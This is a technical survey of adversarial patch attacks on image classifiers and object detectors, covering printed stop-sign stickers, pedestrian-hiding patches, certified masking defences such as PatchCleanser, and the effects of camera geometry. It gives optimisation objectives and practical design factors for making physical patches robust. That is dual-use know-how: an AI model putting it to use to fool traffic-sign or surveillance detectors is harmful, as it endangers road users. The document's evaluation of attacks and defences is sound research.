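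| Confidence threshold | No patch | DPatch | Lee and Kolter's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 55.4 | 39.6 | 13.8 |
| 0.1 | 50.3 | 34.7 | 10.4 |
| 0.5 | 40.9 | 26.8 | 7.2 |

Their summary reports a fall from 55.4 to single digits, but those scores were measured at different thresholds. At equal thresholds, the score still falls severely, to between a quarter and a sixth of its original value. A copy printed on ordinary paper also worked on live webcam video, though it had less effect on distant objects and couldn't hide some that were detected with very high confidence.

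For the kind of patch Brown and colleagues had in mind, the evidence mostly supports their prediction. Lee and Kolter report that YOLOv3 often detected DPatch with high confidence without losing the other objects, and that with normal pixel values the patch did only slightly more harm than a random image. They suggest that once the detector recognises the patch, the attack's objective is nearly satisfied, so the optimiser gains little by suppressing anything else. Damage to other objects comes from an objective that rewards it. The prediction therefore covers patches that compete for a label of their own, and doesn't limit what other patches can do to a detector. Lee and Kolter did not test the toaster sticker itself, and YOLOv3 would have been a poor choice for it because, at the 0.5 threshold, its score for real toasters was zero even without a patch.

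Lee and Kolter's patch also developed zebra stripes, although the attack did not target zebras. Zebras scored worst of all classes at the lowest threshold, perhaps because the detector found false zebras in the patch. Lee and Kolter describe the stripes as a meaningful pattern that is especially salient to the detector. By contrast, they remark that the toaster sticker puts a "deep net toaster" into the image even if people see no toaster in it. Karmon and colleagues judged that the patches in the toaster sticker paper resemble their targets to some extent. Neither group tested whether viewers see a resemblance.

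### Where the patch lies

Brown and colleagues averaged their success rates over random positions, which hides any difference between good and bad positions. Computing new patches for each study is slow, so *ImageNet-Patch* (2022) provides a ready-made set, optimised to work across different models. The paper tests these patches on 127 models, with various shifts and rotations.

In *Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Selection and Location*, Kimhi, Mendelson and Kimhi (2025) moved ten of these patches across photographs in steps of two pixels. Their data set, PatchMap, covers the 50,000 ImageNet validation images and three patch sizes, and records a ResNet-50's prediction at each position. They count any wrong label as a success, not only the target label.

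Even tiny patches can fool the network on most pictures if the best of thousands of positions is chosen for each picture. The 50-pixel "guitar" patch, about 5% of the image, worked in at least one position on 94% of the pictures. At 10 pixels wide, it still did so on 71%. (The paper gives that size as about 2% of the image, but 10 by 10 pixels is only 0.2% of a 224 by 224 picture.) These are best-case figures, and many of the successes may be on pictures that the network only just classified correctly without the patch.

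An attacker in the street can't try thousands of positions, so Kimhi and colleagues also tested a shortcut in which a separate network marks the pixels that belong to an object and the attacker puts the patch where it covers the most object pixels. For the "plate" patch at 50 pixels, this raised the success rate on ResNet-50 from 39% at random positions to 46%. Across the five models and three patches they tested at that size, the gain was between 3 and 7 percentage points, smaller than the 8 to 13 in their abstract.

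Part of the gain may come from covering the object rather than from the pattern. A plain grey square over a dog's face would also cause some errors, and a success rate that counts every wrong label includes them. The toaster sticker beside the banana shows the pattern's effect more clearly, because it covers nothing needed to recognize the banana and produces the label its makers chose.

### Masking the patch out

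Brown and colleagues ended by warning that a network hardened against small changes may gain no protection against a patch, which makes very large changes in one place. Most work on defences at the time dealt with small changes spread over the whole picture.

Some defences find the patch and remove it, but an attacker who knows how the search works can design a patch that evades it. *ViP* (Li and colleagues, 2022) says that these defences had a reported accuracy of about 70% on attacked ImageNet pictures, which fell to about 50% against attackers who knew of the defence. This led researchers to look for certified defences, which come with a proof that no patch of a given size can change the answer on a particular picture.

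Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, found a way to do this with any classifier. They assume that the attacker has one square patch, can put it anywhere with any content, and knows everything about the defence. The defender knows only an upper limit on the patch's size. The defence never has to locate the patch, because it tries masks everywhere:

1. Prepare a set of square masks such that, wherever the patch lies, at least one mask covers it completely.
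2. Apply each mask to the picture in turn and record the classifier's label.
3. If all the labels agree, return that label.
4. Otherwise, take each prediction that disagrees with the majority. Keep its mask in place and add every mask in the set as a second one.
5. If all these two-mask predictions agree with the dissenting label, return it. If they don't, discard it.
6. If no dissenting label survives, return the majority label.

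The masks must be larger than the patch so that at least one of them covers it completely. If neighbouring masks start $s$ pixels apart and the patch is $p$ pixels wide, each mask must be $p + s - 1$ pixels wide. For example, in a picture 224 pixels wide, a patch 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area. With six mask positions along each side, the masks start 33 pixels apart and are 64 pixels wide. There are 36 masks in total, each hiding about 8% of the picture.

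Suppose the picture shows a banana with a toaster sticker. Most masks leave the sticker at least partly visible, so the majority label is "toaster". One mask covers the sticker completely, and the classifier outputs "banana". Adding a second mask anywhere else should not change that label. All 36 predictions agree, so the defence returns "banana". An attacker might design the sticker to produce "vase" under one particular mask. But one of the second masks will cover the sticker, the label will change to "banana", and the defence will discard "vase".

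The proof needs one condition: on the clean picture, the classifier must give the correct label under every possible pair of masks. Suppose it does, and someone then adds a patch. The defence can return a label in three ways, and the correct label wins in each:

- If all the one-mask labels agree, they include the label from the mask that covers the patch. That one is correct, so they all are.
- If a dissenting label survives the second round, one of the second masks covered the patch and gave the correct label. Every other prediction agreed with it, so the dissenting label is correct.
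- If the majority label were wrong, the mask that covers the patch would have produced a correct dissenter. All its two-mask predictions would be correct too, and the defence would have returned it in step 5. So when the defence reaches step 6, the majority label must be correct.

The proof assumes a limit only on the area that the attacker controls, so it holds however strong the changes inside the patch are. This addresses the warning about large perturbations.

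To certify a test picture, the defender checks every pair of masks. With 36 masks, this takes 666 predictions, counting each mask paired with itself. On ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the picture, PatchCleanser labelled 83.9% of clean pictures correctly, and Xiang and colleagues could certify 62.1%. Earlier certified defences reached only about 55% on clean pictures because they relied on networks that process small regions at a time.

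The toaster patch is most reliable at about five times this size. By the same formula, a patch covering 10% of the picture needs masks 96 pixels wide, and two of them can hide over a third of the image. PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls from 66.4% for patches of 1% to 59.0% for patches of 3%. An adversarial poster is even harder to defend against, because a mask that covered the pattern would cover the whole sign.

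### Certified results in 2025 and 2026

*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports the highest figure for ImageNet, certifying 75.5% of pictures against a patch covering 2% of the image, with 84.5% accuracy on clean pictures. The best earlier defence it cites for the same type of network certified 64.9%. CertMask uses a single round of masks, arranged so that six of them cover each possible patch position. If the predictions disagree and one label appears exactly six times, the system returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

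Lyu and colleagues published the work in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026, but its guarantee looks less secure than PatchCleanser's. Their four theorems concern how many masks it takes to cover a patch, and none proves that the final vote must be right. If a patch left the correct label on seven masked copies, rather than six, and turned all the others to "toaster", no label would appear exactly six times and the majority vote would return "toaster". Some of their numbers are also hard to reconcile. They report certifying about 66.8% of pictures against patches 130 pixels wide, which need masks wider than that, but elsewhere they report only 62% with masks of 120 pixels. The 75.5% figure is best treated as a claim until someone proves that the vote is always right when a picture is certified.

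Other figures in the same range are for an easier goal, certified detection, which lets the system raise an alarm instead of recovering the right label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports 70.1% and 73.6% on ImageNet for two types of network, again with a 2% patch. An attacker could exploit this kind of defence by triggering alarms repeatedly. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) relaxes the goal differently, certifying that the correct label stays among the classifier's top few guesses. That allows much larger patches, and it still certifies between 29.9% and 57.3% of samples with patches 96 pixels wide. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends certified defences to classifiers that give a picture several labels by treating each label as a separate yes-or-no question.

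All these tests begin with a clean picture whose correct label is known, whereas a deployed system receives a picture that may already contain a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier masking defences can't issue a certificate in that case. Without the true label, such a defence has to check that every masked prediction matches the prediction for the unmasked picture. If a patch has fooled the classifier, covering the patch with a mask changes the prediction, so the check fails. The defence may still return the right label, but it can't certify that label. *MRCert* uses up to four masks at once to avoid this problem, and reports certifying 35.1% of patched ImageNet pictures. The patches were only 16 pixels wide, a quarter of the area of those in the usual 2% test.

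Road signs show how much certification depends on the pictures. Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, applied PatchCleanser to German signs with a patch covering 2.4% of the picture. With two normally trained networks, they could certify only 1.7% to 4.8% of the pictures. A mask in the middle of a speed-limit sign hides the digits, and without them a 30 looks the same as an 80. Against actual patches, the defence slightly lowered accuracy, from 76.6% to 74.6% for the better of the two networks.

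They then trained the networks on signs with pairs of masks over them, so that the networks learned to use whatever remained visible. Certified accuracy rose to between 53.5% and 60.0%, and the better network labelled 85.7% of attacked signs correctly. The study is small, with 2,000 test pictures and one training run per setting, and it used only digital patches.

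## Printed attacks under changes of angle, distance and camera

In 2017 Eykholt and colleagues tested their attack, Robust Physical Perturbations (RP2), outdoors on full-size road signs. Unlike a patch pasted into a digital picture, it had to work after being printed and photographed. They mainly aimed to make a classifier label a stop sign "Speed Limit 45".

### How RP2 computes a pattern

RP2 averages over many views, like expectation over transformation, but many of its views are real photographs. The researchers photographed stop signs at different distances and angles and in different light. They then added synthetic variety by cropping at random, changing the brightness and distorting the geometry. Their reason was that formulas for rotation and brightness can miss physical effects that a photograph contains. The pattern $\delta$ solves

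$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\,\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\, J\big(f_\theta(x_i + T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\, y^*\big)$$

where $X^V$ is the collection of views, $y^*$ the target class, and $J$ a loss that is small when the classifier gives the target a high probability. The function $T_i$ fits the pattern to the sign in photograph $i$, so that a tilted sign carries a tilted pattern. The first term keeps the changes small.

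$M_x$ is the mask, a grid of ones where the attacker may change the sign and zeros elsewhere. The ones cover the whole sign for the stop-sign poster, but only a few regions for the stickers. To find those regions, the researchers first optimised over the whole sign with a penalty on the sum of the absolute changes, which tends to leave most pixels untouched and concentrate the changes where they are most effective. They then placed graffiti-like shapes over those areas and optimised again.

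NPS is the non-printability score, which Eykholt and colleagues adapted from work by Sharif and colleagues on adversarial spectacle frames:

$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

$P$ is the set of colours the printer can produce, and $R(\delta)$ is the set of colours in the pattern. The penalty compares each colour in the pattern with every printable colour and multiplies the differences together. Suppose a printer could produce only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey of 0.5 would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a light grey of 0.9 would score 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and pure white would score zero. The penalty therefore pushes the pattern towards printable colours. It doesn't model the errors a printer makes with those colours. Athalye and colleagues dealt with such errors for their turtle by including random colour shifts among the transformations.

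### The poster and the stickers on the road

The researchers attacked two classifiers they had trained themselves. LISA-CNN classifies 17 common American signs. GTSRB-CNN classifies German signs, but the researchers replaced the German stop signs with American ones because they had no German stop signs to test.

In the stationary test, the researchers photographed each altered sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) away and up to 60 degrees to the side. They counted an attack as successful only if the classifier gave the target label and recognised an unaltered sign from the same position. For the drive-by test, they fixed a phone to a car, began filming about 250 feet (76 metres) from the sign and drove towards it at up to 20 miles an hour. They cropped every tenth frame to the sign and ran the classifier on it.

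| Altered sign | Classifier | Target | Stationary photographs | Drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop-sign poster | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 10 of 15 | no test |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |
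| Right-turn poster with a faded arrow | LISA-CNN | Stop | 11 of 15 | no test |

All the photographs taken more than 15 degrees off centre were taken from 10 feet or closer. That is reasonable for a straight road, where a sign 3 metres to the side is 45 degrees off centre when it is 3 metres ahead, but only about 14 degrees off when it is 12 metres ahead.

The drive-by percentages probably come from few frames. A car at a steady 20 miles an hour covers 250 feet in about 8.5 seconds. If the phone filmed 30 frames a second, taking every tenth frame would give about 26 pictures per drive, or more if the car went slower. A success rate of 84.8% would defeat a majority vote over the whole drive. A vote over only the last few frames might still give "stop" if the stickers failed mostly near the sign.

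The results give some reason to suspect that they did. The "LOVE" and "HATE" stickers worked in every photograph taken from 15 feet or further, but four of their five failures came at 5 feet, including one from straight ahead. The abstract stickers always produced the target class at 5 feet, but with less confidence than from further away. At 45 degrees, the confidence was only 37% for "Speed Limit 45", compared with 31% for "Stop".

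Some of the counted successes also had low confidence. From one position, the classifier labeled the faded arrow "Stop" with 13% confidence, and "Yield" also rounded to 13%. A classifier with 17 labels has to output one of them, even when there is little evidence for any.

### Do the altered signs look like speed-limit signs?

The poster still looks like a stop sign, not like its target class. The stickers resemble their target slightly more, because an American speed-limit sign is a white rectangle with black lettering and the stickers are also black and white, but they contain no digits. Similar abstract stickers also made GTSRB-CNN output "Speed Limit 80", and the German sign has black digits on a white disc with a red rim. The stickers therefore share at most two colours with their targets. Eykholt and colleagues did not ask viewers what else they saw.

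The stickers seem to raise the scores of a whole family of signs. In 9 of the 12 photographs where GTSRB-CNN output "Speed Limit 80", its second choice was another speed limit, 70 or 100. Similarly, the turtle's wrong labels were often other guns.

A coffee mug gave a different result. The researchers put a sticker on it to make Inception v3 label it "cash machine", which worked in 10 of 14 photographs. The model labelled the mug "pitcher" in the other four, and its second choice in the ten successes was always "pitcher" or "vase", both of which resemble the mug rather than the target. This is probably because a sticker leaves most of the mug visible, so the mug's own features still raise the scores of similar vessels, whereas the attack on the turtle recoloured its whole surface. Near misses can therefore reflect the object as well as the pattern, so they are poor evidence that a pattern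 resembles its target.

### Careful cropping and the dispute over detectors

All these results depend on cropping each picture by hand to match the clean photographs used to compute the pattern. When Lu and colleagues gave two detectors whole scenes containing the altered signs, the signs fooled neither detector.

Eykholt and colleagues replied in part by repeating the test of the abstract stickers with random crops that always contained most or all of the sign. LISA-CNN gave the target label 70% of the time on average, and a wrong label of any kind 90% of the time. For GTSRB-CNN, the figures were 60% and 100%. With careful crops, the target rates had been 100% and 80%. Loose cropping lowered the target rate by 20 to 30 percentage points, but most of the attack's effect remained. Cropping alone probably doesn't explain why the stickers had no effect on the detectors, which were also different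 networks, trained on other pictures. Nobody had optimised the stickers to fool them.

The group also replied with a new attack. They improved RP2 and computed patterns against the YOLO detector itself, which needs no cropping. The patterns made the detector miss the stop sign rather than report a speed limit, though missing a stop sign is still dangerous on a road.

None of the tests in this section used a production car's sign-recognition system. Such a system may combine evidence from many frames or use other sensors, and an attacker would not normally have its weights. The original RP2 results are all white-box, and Eykholt and colleagues left black-box attacks as an open question.

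### What a camera loses with distance and angle

A simple camera model gives the width of a flat object in the picture:

$$w = \frac{f\,W\cos\varphi}{Z}$$

$W$ is the object's real width, $Z$ its distance and $\varphi$ the angle by which it is turned away from the camera. The focal length $f$, measured in pixels, describes the camera's magnification. For a patch 24 cm square and a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels:

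| View | Size in the picture | Part of the patch in one pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 2 metres, facing the camera | 120 × 120 pixels | 2 × 2 mm |
| 10 metres, facing the camera | 24 × 24 pixels | 10 × 10 mm |
| 10 metres, turned sideways by 60 degrees | 12 × 24 pixels | 20 mm across, 10 mm down |

The patch covers 14,400 pixels in the first view and 288 in the last, a fiftyfold drop, so fine detail is lost. At 10 metres, each pixel holds roughly the average of what 25 pixels showed at 2 metres. A checkerboard with squares 2 mm wide is clearly visible at 2 metres but becomes an almost even grey at 10 metres, because each pixel mixes about as much black as white. A black square 4 cm wide still covers 4 × 4 pixels at 10 metres and stays black.

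To show stripes, a camera needs at least two pixels for each pair of dark and light stripes. At 10 metres, each pair must be at least 2 cm wide. Turning the patch sideways by 60 degrees raises this minimum to 4 cm for vertical stripes but leaves it at 2 cm for horizontal ones, because the turn makes the patch look narrower but not shorter.

The picture loses more detail before it reaches the network. If software shrinks a frame from 1,920 to 640 pixels wide, the width of the patch at 10 metres falls from 24 pixels to 8. Movement also blurs the patch. A pedestrian crossing the view at 1.5 metres per second, 10 metres away, moves 150 pixels per second across the original frame. An exposure of a fiftieth of a second then blurs the patch by 3 pixels, an eighth of its width.

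The same formula applies to the drive-by test. A stop sign is 76 cm wide, so at 250 feet it would be about 10 pixels across in this camera. If the sign was about that small in the earliest sampled frames, the finer parts of the poster's pattern would have been lost, and the poster must have fooled the classifier in those frames through broad areas of slightly altered colour.

### Smoother patterns and larger blocks

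An attacker can discourage fine detail from the start by adding a smoothness penalty, usually the total variation of the patch:

$$\mathrm{TV}(p) = \sum_{r,c}\sqrt{d_{\text{down}}(r,c)^2+d_{\text{right}}(r,c)^2}$$

For the pixel in row $r$ and column $c$ of the patch $p$, $d_{\text{down}}$ is the difference in value from the pixel below it and $d_{\text{right}}$ is the difference from the pixel to its right. A single row of eight pixels that alternate between black (0) and white (1) has a total of 7, while a row of four black pixels followed by four white ones has a total of 1. The optimiser can still use strong contrast, but every edge adds to the penalty.

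Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, build the patch from superpixels, small regions of one flat colour. At every training step, an algorithm groups neighbouring pixels of similar colour and replaces each group with its average. They worked out how to pass gradients back through the grouping, so the optimiser can adjust the regions' boundaries as well as their colours. The idea is that a flat region survives blurring better than a gradual change of colour or scattered fine dots.

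Their patches hide people from YOLOv2, an older version of the YOLO detector. The attack lowers the detector's highest objectness score, which is its confidence that some object is present. The training objective includes no other label, so the patch has no target class to resemble. If a viewer sees a face or an animal in such a patch, that can't be evidence that robust patches look like their targets. These tests are evidence only of how well printed or displayed patterns survive changes of view.

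In the digital test, a patch of random pixels lowered the detector's average precision from 100 to 92.2, an earlier patch by Thys and colleagues lowered it to 25.0, and the two main superpixel patches lowered it to 22.2 and 16.3. Patches with fewer than about 1,000 regions did not work well, and using many more than 1,000 did not improve the results.

If a 24 cm patch were divided into 1,000 regions, each would be about 7.6 mm wide. At 10 metres, each pixel of the example camera covers 1 cm, so neighbouring regions would start to merge. This comparison is rough because the digital test also shrinks the patch to fit each picture, but it may explain why even blocky patches weaken with distance.

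To compare patches fairly in the real world, Bagley and colleagues displayed them on a flat screen in front of life-size cardboard cut-outs of six celebrities in a laboratory. This setup kept each patch's position and each cut-out's pose constant. They varied the camera's distance from 2 to 9 metres and its viewing angle by up to 45 degrees to either side and 20 degrees up or down. They used a black screen and a screen of random noise as controls.

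The superpixel patches lowered the detector's confidence more than the earlier patch did at most distances and angles. All the trained patches tended to weaken as the camera moved away, though with large, unexplained jumps. The detector's confidence in cut-outs without a patch also fell with distance, so a missed person at 9 metres is weaker evidence that a patch works than one missed at 2 metres. Some effect remained at steep angles. A patch seen at 45 degrees keeps 71% of its width, so the change is milder than at the 60 degrees in the example.

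The test used a screen, which emits its own light and needs no printer, so it doesn't show how printing would affect the attack. The patches also worked less well on real people than on cardboard, and both kinds failed in most cases when people turned, leaned and moved their arms. The superpixel patches transferred to several other detectors in digital tests, but Bagley and colleagues judged the physical transfer results too poor to report.

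### Tests within arm's reach

Two recent tests of printed patterns used distances of at most 1.5 metres. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (Yan, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people wore a printed patch 24 cm square. The attack lowers the detector's confidence in "person", pushes its boxes away from the person, and interferes with the step that removes duplicate boxes. Further penalties keep the patch smooth and close to medium brightness, which should make it easier to print.

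The researchers tested the patch at 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres, straight on and at 30 degrees to either side, with 20 trials for each combination. It worked best between 1 and 1.5 metres and when the person faced the camera. It worked less well at 30 degrees, though the researchers still considered its performance acceptable.

These tests are at the easy end of the range. By the formula above, the patch would be 160 pixels wide at 1.5 metres, larger than in any row of the table, and a turn of 30 degrees narrows it by only 13%. Most surveillance cameras are much further from the people they film, though Yan and colleagues describe 1.5 metres as typical of far-range surveillance. With 20 trials per setting, a difference of three or four successes may be due to chance.

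The patch worked less well at half a metre, and the stickers similarly failed at 5 feet, so having more pixels doesn't always help the attacker. Very close to the camera, the patch may appear larger than it did in training, and part of the person may be outside the picture.

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, altered only a thin ring around the edge of a traffic sign, covering under 10% of the picture on average and leaving the digits and arrows clear. The attack is untargeted, so any wrong label counts as a success. They printed whole altered signs on A4 paper, photographed them with a phone from 0.5, 1 and 1.5 metres and from up to 15 degrees to either side, and cropped the pictures. All four of their networks labelled the unaltered printouts correctly.

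The altered signs fooled the network used to compute their patterns 78.3% of the time. Three other networks made errors on 43.3% to 51.7% of the photographs. That is a fairly good black-box result, but the researchers printed the patterns that had transferred best in digital tests, so a typical pattern would probably do worse.

Turning the sheet by 15 degrees made little difference, as expected, since it narrows the sheet by only 3%. But success fell with distance, and Ji and colleagues suggest this is because the sheets are much smaller than real signs. A sheet 21 cm wide at 1.5 metres looks as wide as a 76 cm sign at 5.4 metres, so the test represents a somewhat longer distance than the one used. Still, a lack of pixels can hardly be the whole explanation, because even the camera in the example would show a 21 cm sign at 1.5 metres as 140 pixels wide, and the network's input is only 128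 pixels wide. Slight blurring by the lens or the phone's processing may matter more.

### Cameras that look down

Cameras on drones and lamp posts point steeply downward, and drones are also farther from the target. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to hide a car from YOLOv3, which they had trained further on overhead pictures. They compared a sheet of about 119 by 84 cm on the roof with strips of 320 by 20 cm on the ground, on two or three sides of the car.

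In digital tests, the strips on three sides worked best, lowering the detector's objectness score by 85.5% on average. Outdoors, the roof patch worked better than the strips, reducing the score to between about 0.20 and 0.34 of its normal value. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch staying visible more consistently. This is plausible because, from 50 metres up, the camera in the example would show the roof patch as about 24 by 17 pixels but each strip as only 4 pixels wide, too narrow to carry much of a pattern. From an angle, the car can also hide a strip on its far side.

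Adding simulated fog and lighting changes during training did not reliably make the patches more robust and sometimes made them worse, although the researchers had expected it to help.

Patterned clothing also has to work when the wearer changes pose. Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, say that even a small shift in camera angle or pose can sharply reduce a physical patch's success. They design clothing for high-mounted cameras by rendering moving 3D figures, and their training objective rewards long, unbroken runs of frames in which the detector misses the person.

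The order of the misses matters because many systems track a person from frame to frame. Two attacks that each hide someone in 75 of 100 frames have the same success rate per frame but can affect tracking differently. If the detector finds the person in every fourth frame, a tracker that can bridge a gap of three frames never loses them. If the detector finds the person in the first 25 frames and in none of the next 75, the same tracker loses them.

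### One patch across a whole scene

Each field test covers only the positions where someone placed a camera. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) wanted to measure a single fixed patch from many more positions. They photograph a real scene from many sides and use 3D Gaussian splatting to reconstruct it as a cloud of small coloured blobs, which software can draw from new viewpoints. Then they compute a patch for one chosen view and attach it to the object in the reconstruction, using extra blobs that must stay on the object's surface and leave the rest of the scene unchanged.

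To check the reconstruction, they printed the same patches and fixed them to real objects in seven scenes: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took an average of about 305 photographs per scene and rendered the reconstructed scene from each camera position. The patches were designed to make a vision transformer, a newer type of classifier, predict a chosen target class. The table gives the percentage of pictures labelled as the target class. For comparison, it includes the common shortcut of stretching a flat patch to fit the view and pasting it in.

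| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | Reconstructed scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15° to 45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | over 45° | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1 to 3 m | under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1 to 3 m | 15° to 45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1 to 3 m | over 45° | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| Over 3 m | under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
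| Over 3 m | 15° to 45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | all | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

In the real photographs, the patches produced their target less than half the time. Distance had a clear effect, with success below 25% in both groups beyond 3 metres. The effect of angle is harder to interpret. Beyond 45 degrees, the patches almost never worked from under a metre but worked two times in three from 1 to 3 metres. Moving back only makes a patch smaller, so geometry can't explain this. Probably the photographs at these two distances mostly show different objects, and some patches were better than others.

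The third row also shows that a common test, pasting a transformed patch into pictures, can overestimate success. It predicted about 60% success where the printed patch failed almost completely. Many published success rates come from this kind of test, so they may be too high for oblique views.

Yuan and Zhang report that the reconstruction agrees 99.3% with the real photographs. This figure makes the reconstruction look more accurate than it is, because it compares only the two overall averages, 45.3% and 46.0%, so errors in opposite directions cancel. On the same measure, the pasted patch gets 93.5% despite the results in the third row. The separate rows show that the reconstruction is accurate up to 3 metres but greatly overstates the attack's success beyond that. Yuan and Zhang therefore base their later conclusions on the shorter distances.

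After checking the method, they drew 2,457 views of each of 87 further scenes, 28 of them street scenes with traffic signs filmed from cars. Success was highest near the view used to compute the patch and fell as the camera moved away from that view. Rotating the camera about its own line of sight mattered least, since that leaves the patch the same size and shape. Larger patches worked better but failed at the same kinds of angle and distance. Targeted patches worked over a narrower range of views than untargeted ones, as one would expect, since only one wrong label counts as success for a targeted patch and many do for an untargeted one.

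In the street scenes, the attacks aimed to make a detector miss the sign, and the results differed depending on which way the camera moved from the original view. Moving one way could make the sign more oblique, while moving the other way brought it closer to face-on. Two detectors also failed in different ranges of views, so an attacker who had tested a patch on one could not rely on the same positions with the other.

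Yuan and Zhang varied how they trained the targeted patches. Patches trained without random transformations almost never worked away from the original view. Most of the gain came from randomly changing perspective, rotation, position and size. Training with only blur, noise and image compression achieved almost nothing, as did training with only a simulated low-resolution camera. Adding these effects to the geometric changes helped somewhat over a range of distances. This fits the disappointing results for weather effects in the aerial test.

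The smoothness penalty helped slightly at favourable distances. Changing the weight of the non-printability score made hardly any difference, even between zero and five times the usual value. But this comparison used only rendered pictures, so it shows that an attacker can restrict a patch to printable colours with little loss of effectiveness, but not how much the restriction helps once someone prints the patch.

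## Why a robust attack might come to show its target class

In the background section of their 2018 paper, Elsayed and colleagues compare three adversarial images. The first is the panda labelled "gibbon", whose perturbation looks meaningless to people. The second is a picture of a cat that Athalye altered so that a classifier labels it a computer from many views, and Elsayed and colleagues see computer-like features in it. The third is the toaster sticker. They observe that attacks optimised on more models or viewpoints "sometimes appear more meaningful to humans", and suggest that such attacks carry real information about the target class.

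The three images differ in too many ways to isolate a cause. The panda attack took one small step and had no target class to resemble. The cat attack had a target and many views, but only one model. The sticker had a target, many views, many background photographs and five models, and its colours could change without limit. The paper's claim is also limited to "sometimes", and the paper gives no count of robust attacks that look meaningless.

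Lee and Kolter are more sceptical about the sticker. They call it a "deep net toaster", which allows that people may see no toaster at all. Class activation maps can make that idea fairly exact. Each map divides a class's score among the regions of a picture, so that the regions' shares add up to the score. *Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (Boopathy, Liu and colleagues, 2020) proves that a successful attack must change these maps. In the earlier example, banana scores 4 and toaster scores 1. For "toaster" to win, the fall in the banana score and the rise in the toaster score must total at least 3, so the two maps must also change by at least 3 in total, however faint the perturbation.

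In one of their examples, an attack on a picture of a monkey weakened the map for "monkey" and strengthened the map for "fish", with a perturbation size of only 0.02. The network's evidence for a target class can therefore increase without people seeing the target. When the attack has to be robust, several mechanisms might also make the target visible.

### Averaging over views removes fine detail

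When an attacker averages over positions, fine patterns cancel and coarse ones survive. Consider a linear filter, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. Suppose its weights form vertical stripes that repeat every $P$ pixels, so that the weight in column $x$ is $\cos(2\pi x/P)$. If the pattern always appears in the same place, the gradient is the same set of stripes, and the attacker can simply copy them. If the pattern is equally likely to appear in two positions one pixel apart, the attacker follows the average of two gradients:

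$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[\cos\tfrac{2\pi x}{P}+\cos\tfrac{2\pi (x+1)}{P}\Big]=\cos\tfrac{\pi}{P}\;\cos\tfrac{2\pi (x+1/2)}{P}$$

The average has stripes of the same period, but their strength is multiplied by $\cos(\pi/P)$. With a period of 2, each light stripe falls on a dark one and nothing remains. With a period of 16, the factor is $\cos(\pi/16)$, so about 98% remains. More positions remove coarser patterns too:

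| Period of the stripes | Left after two positions | Left after eight neighbouring positions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 pixels | 0% | 0% |
| 4 pixels | 71% | 0% |
| 16 pixels | 98% | 64% |
| 64 pixels | over 99% | 97% |

Rotation and resizing have a similar effect, especially near the edges of a patch. Turning a patch 50 pixels wide by 5 degrees moves the middle of each edge by about 2.2 pixels. That is more than a full period for the finest stripes in the table, but only about a seventh of a period for stripes that repeat every 16 pixels.

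Real networks probably lose less fine detail than this calculation suggests. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter across the whole image, so a fine pattern can activate the filter wherever it lies. But many layers skip positions or pool neighbouring outputs, so the response depends on exactly where the pattern falls on the pixel grid. *Feature Visualization* (2017), an article on visualizing what a network responds to, suggests that this skipping and pooling is an important source of the fine checkerboards in gradients. Small random shifts remove much of that effect.

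Averaging over views therefore helps explain why robust attacks have visible shapes, but a coarse pattern doesn't have to look like its target. Eykholt and colleagues' black and white stickers were coarse enough to work from 12 metres away, yet they shared at most two colours with their target, a speed-limit sign. The patch that developed zebra stripes had no target class.

*Traversing the Subspace of Adversarial Patches* (Bayer, Becker and colleagues, 2024) analysed 375 patches that hide people from a detector. The patches came from five combinations of settings for rotation, size and training schedule. On a test image, patches with the same settings tended to change the detector's internal activity in similar ways, although three of the five combinations overlapped. The range of views may therefore have a detectable effect on a patch even when the patch has no target class, but the training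 schedule could also explain the grouping. Bayer and colleagues add that there is no straightforward explanation of why a patch looks the way it does.

### Averaging over models removes their peculiarities

Part of each network's gradient is shared with other networks, and part comes from its own architecture and random starting weights. If the network-specific parts are independent, averaging the gradients of $n$ networks shrinks them by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$ and leaves the shared part intact. The factor is 2.2 for five networks, 3.2 for ten and 10 for a hundred, so each added network helps less than the one before.

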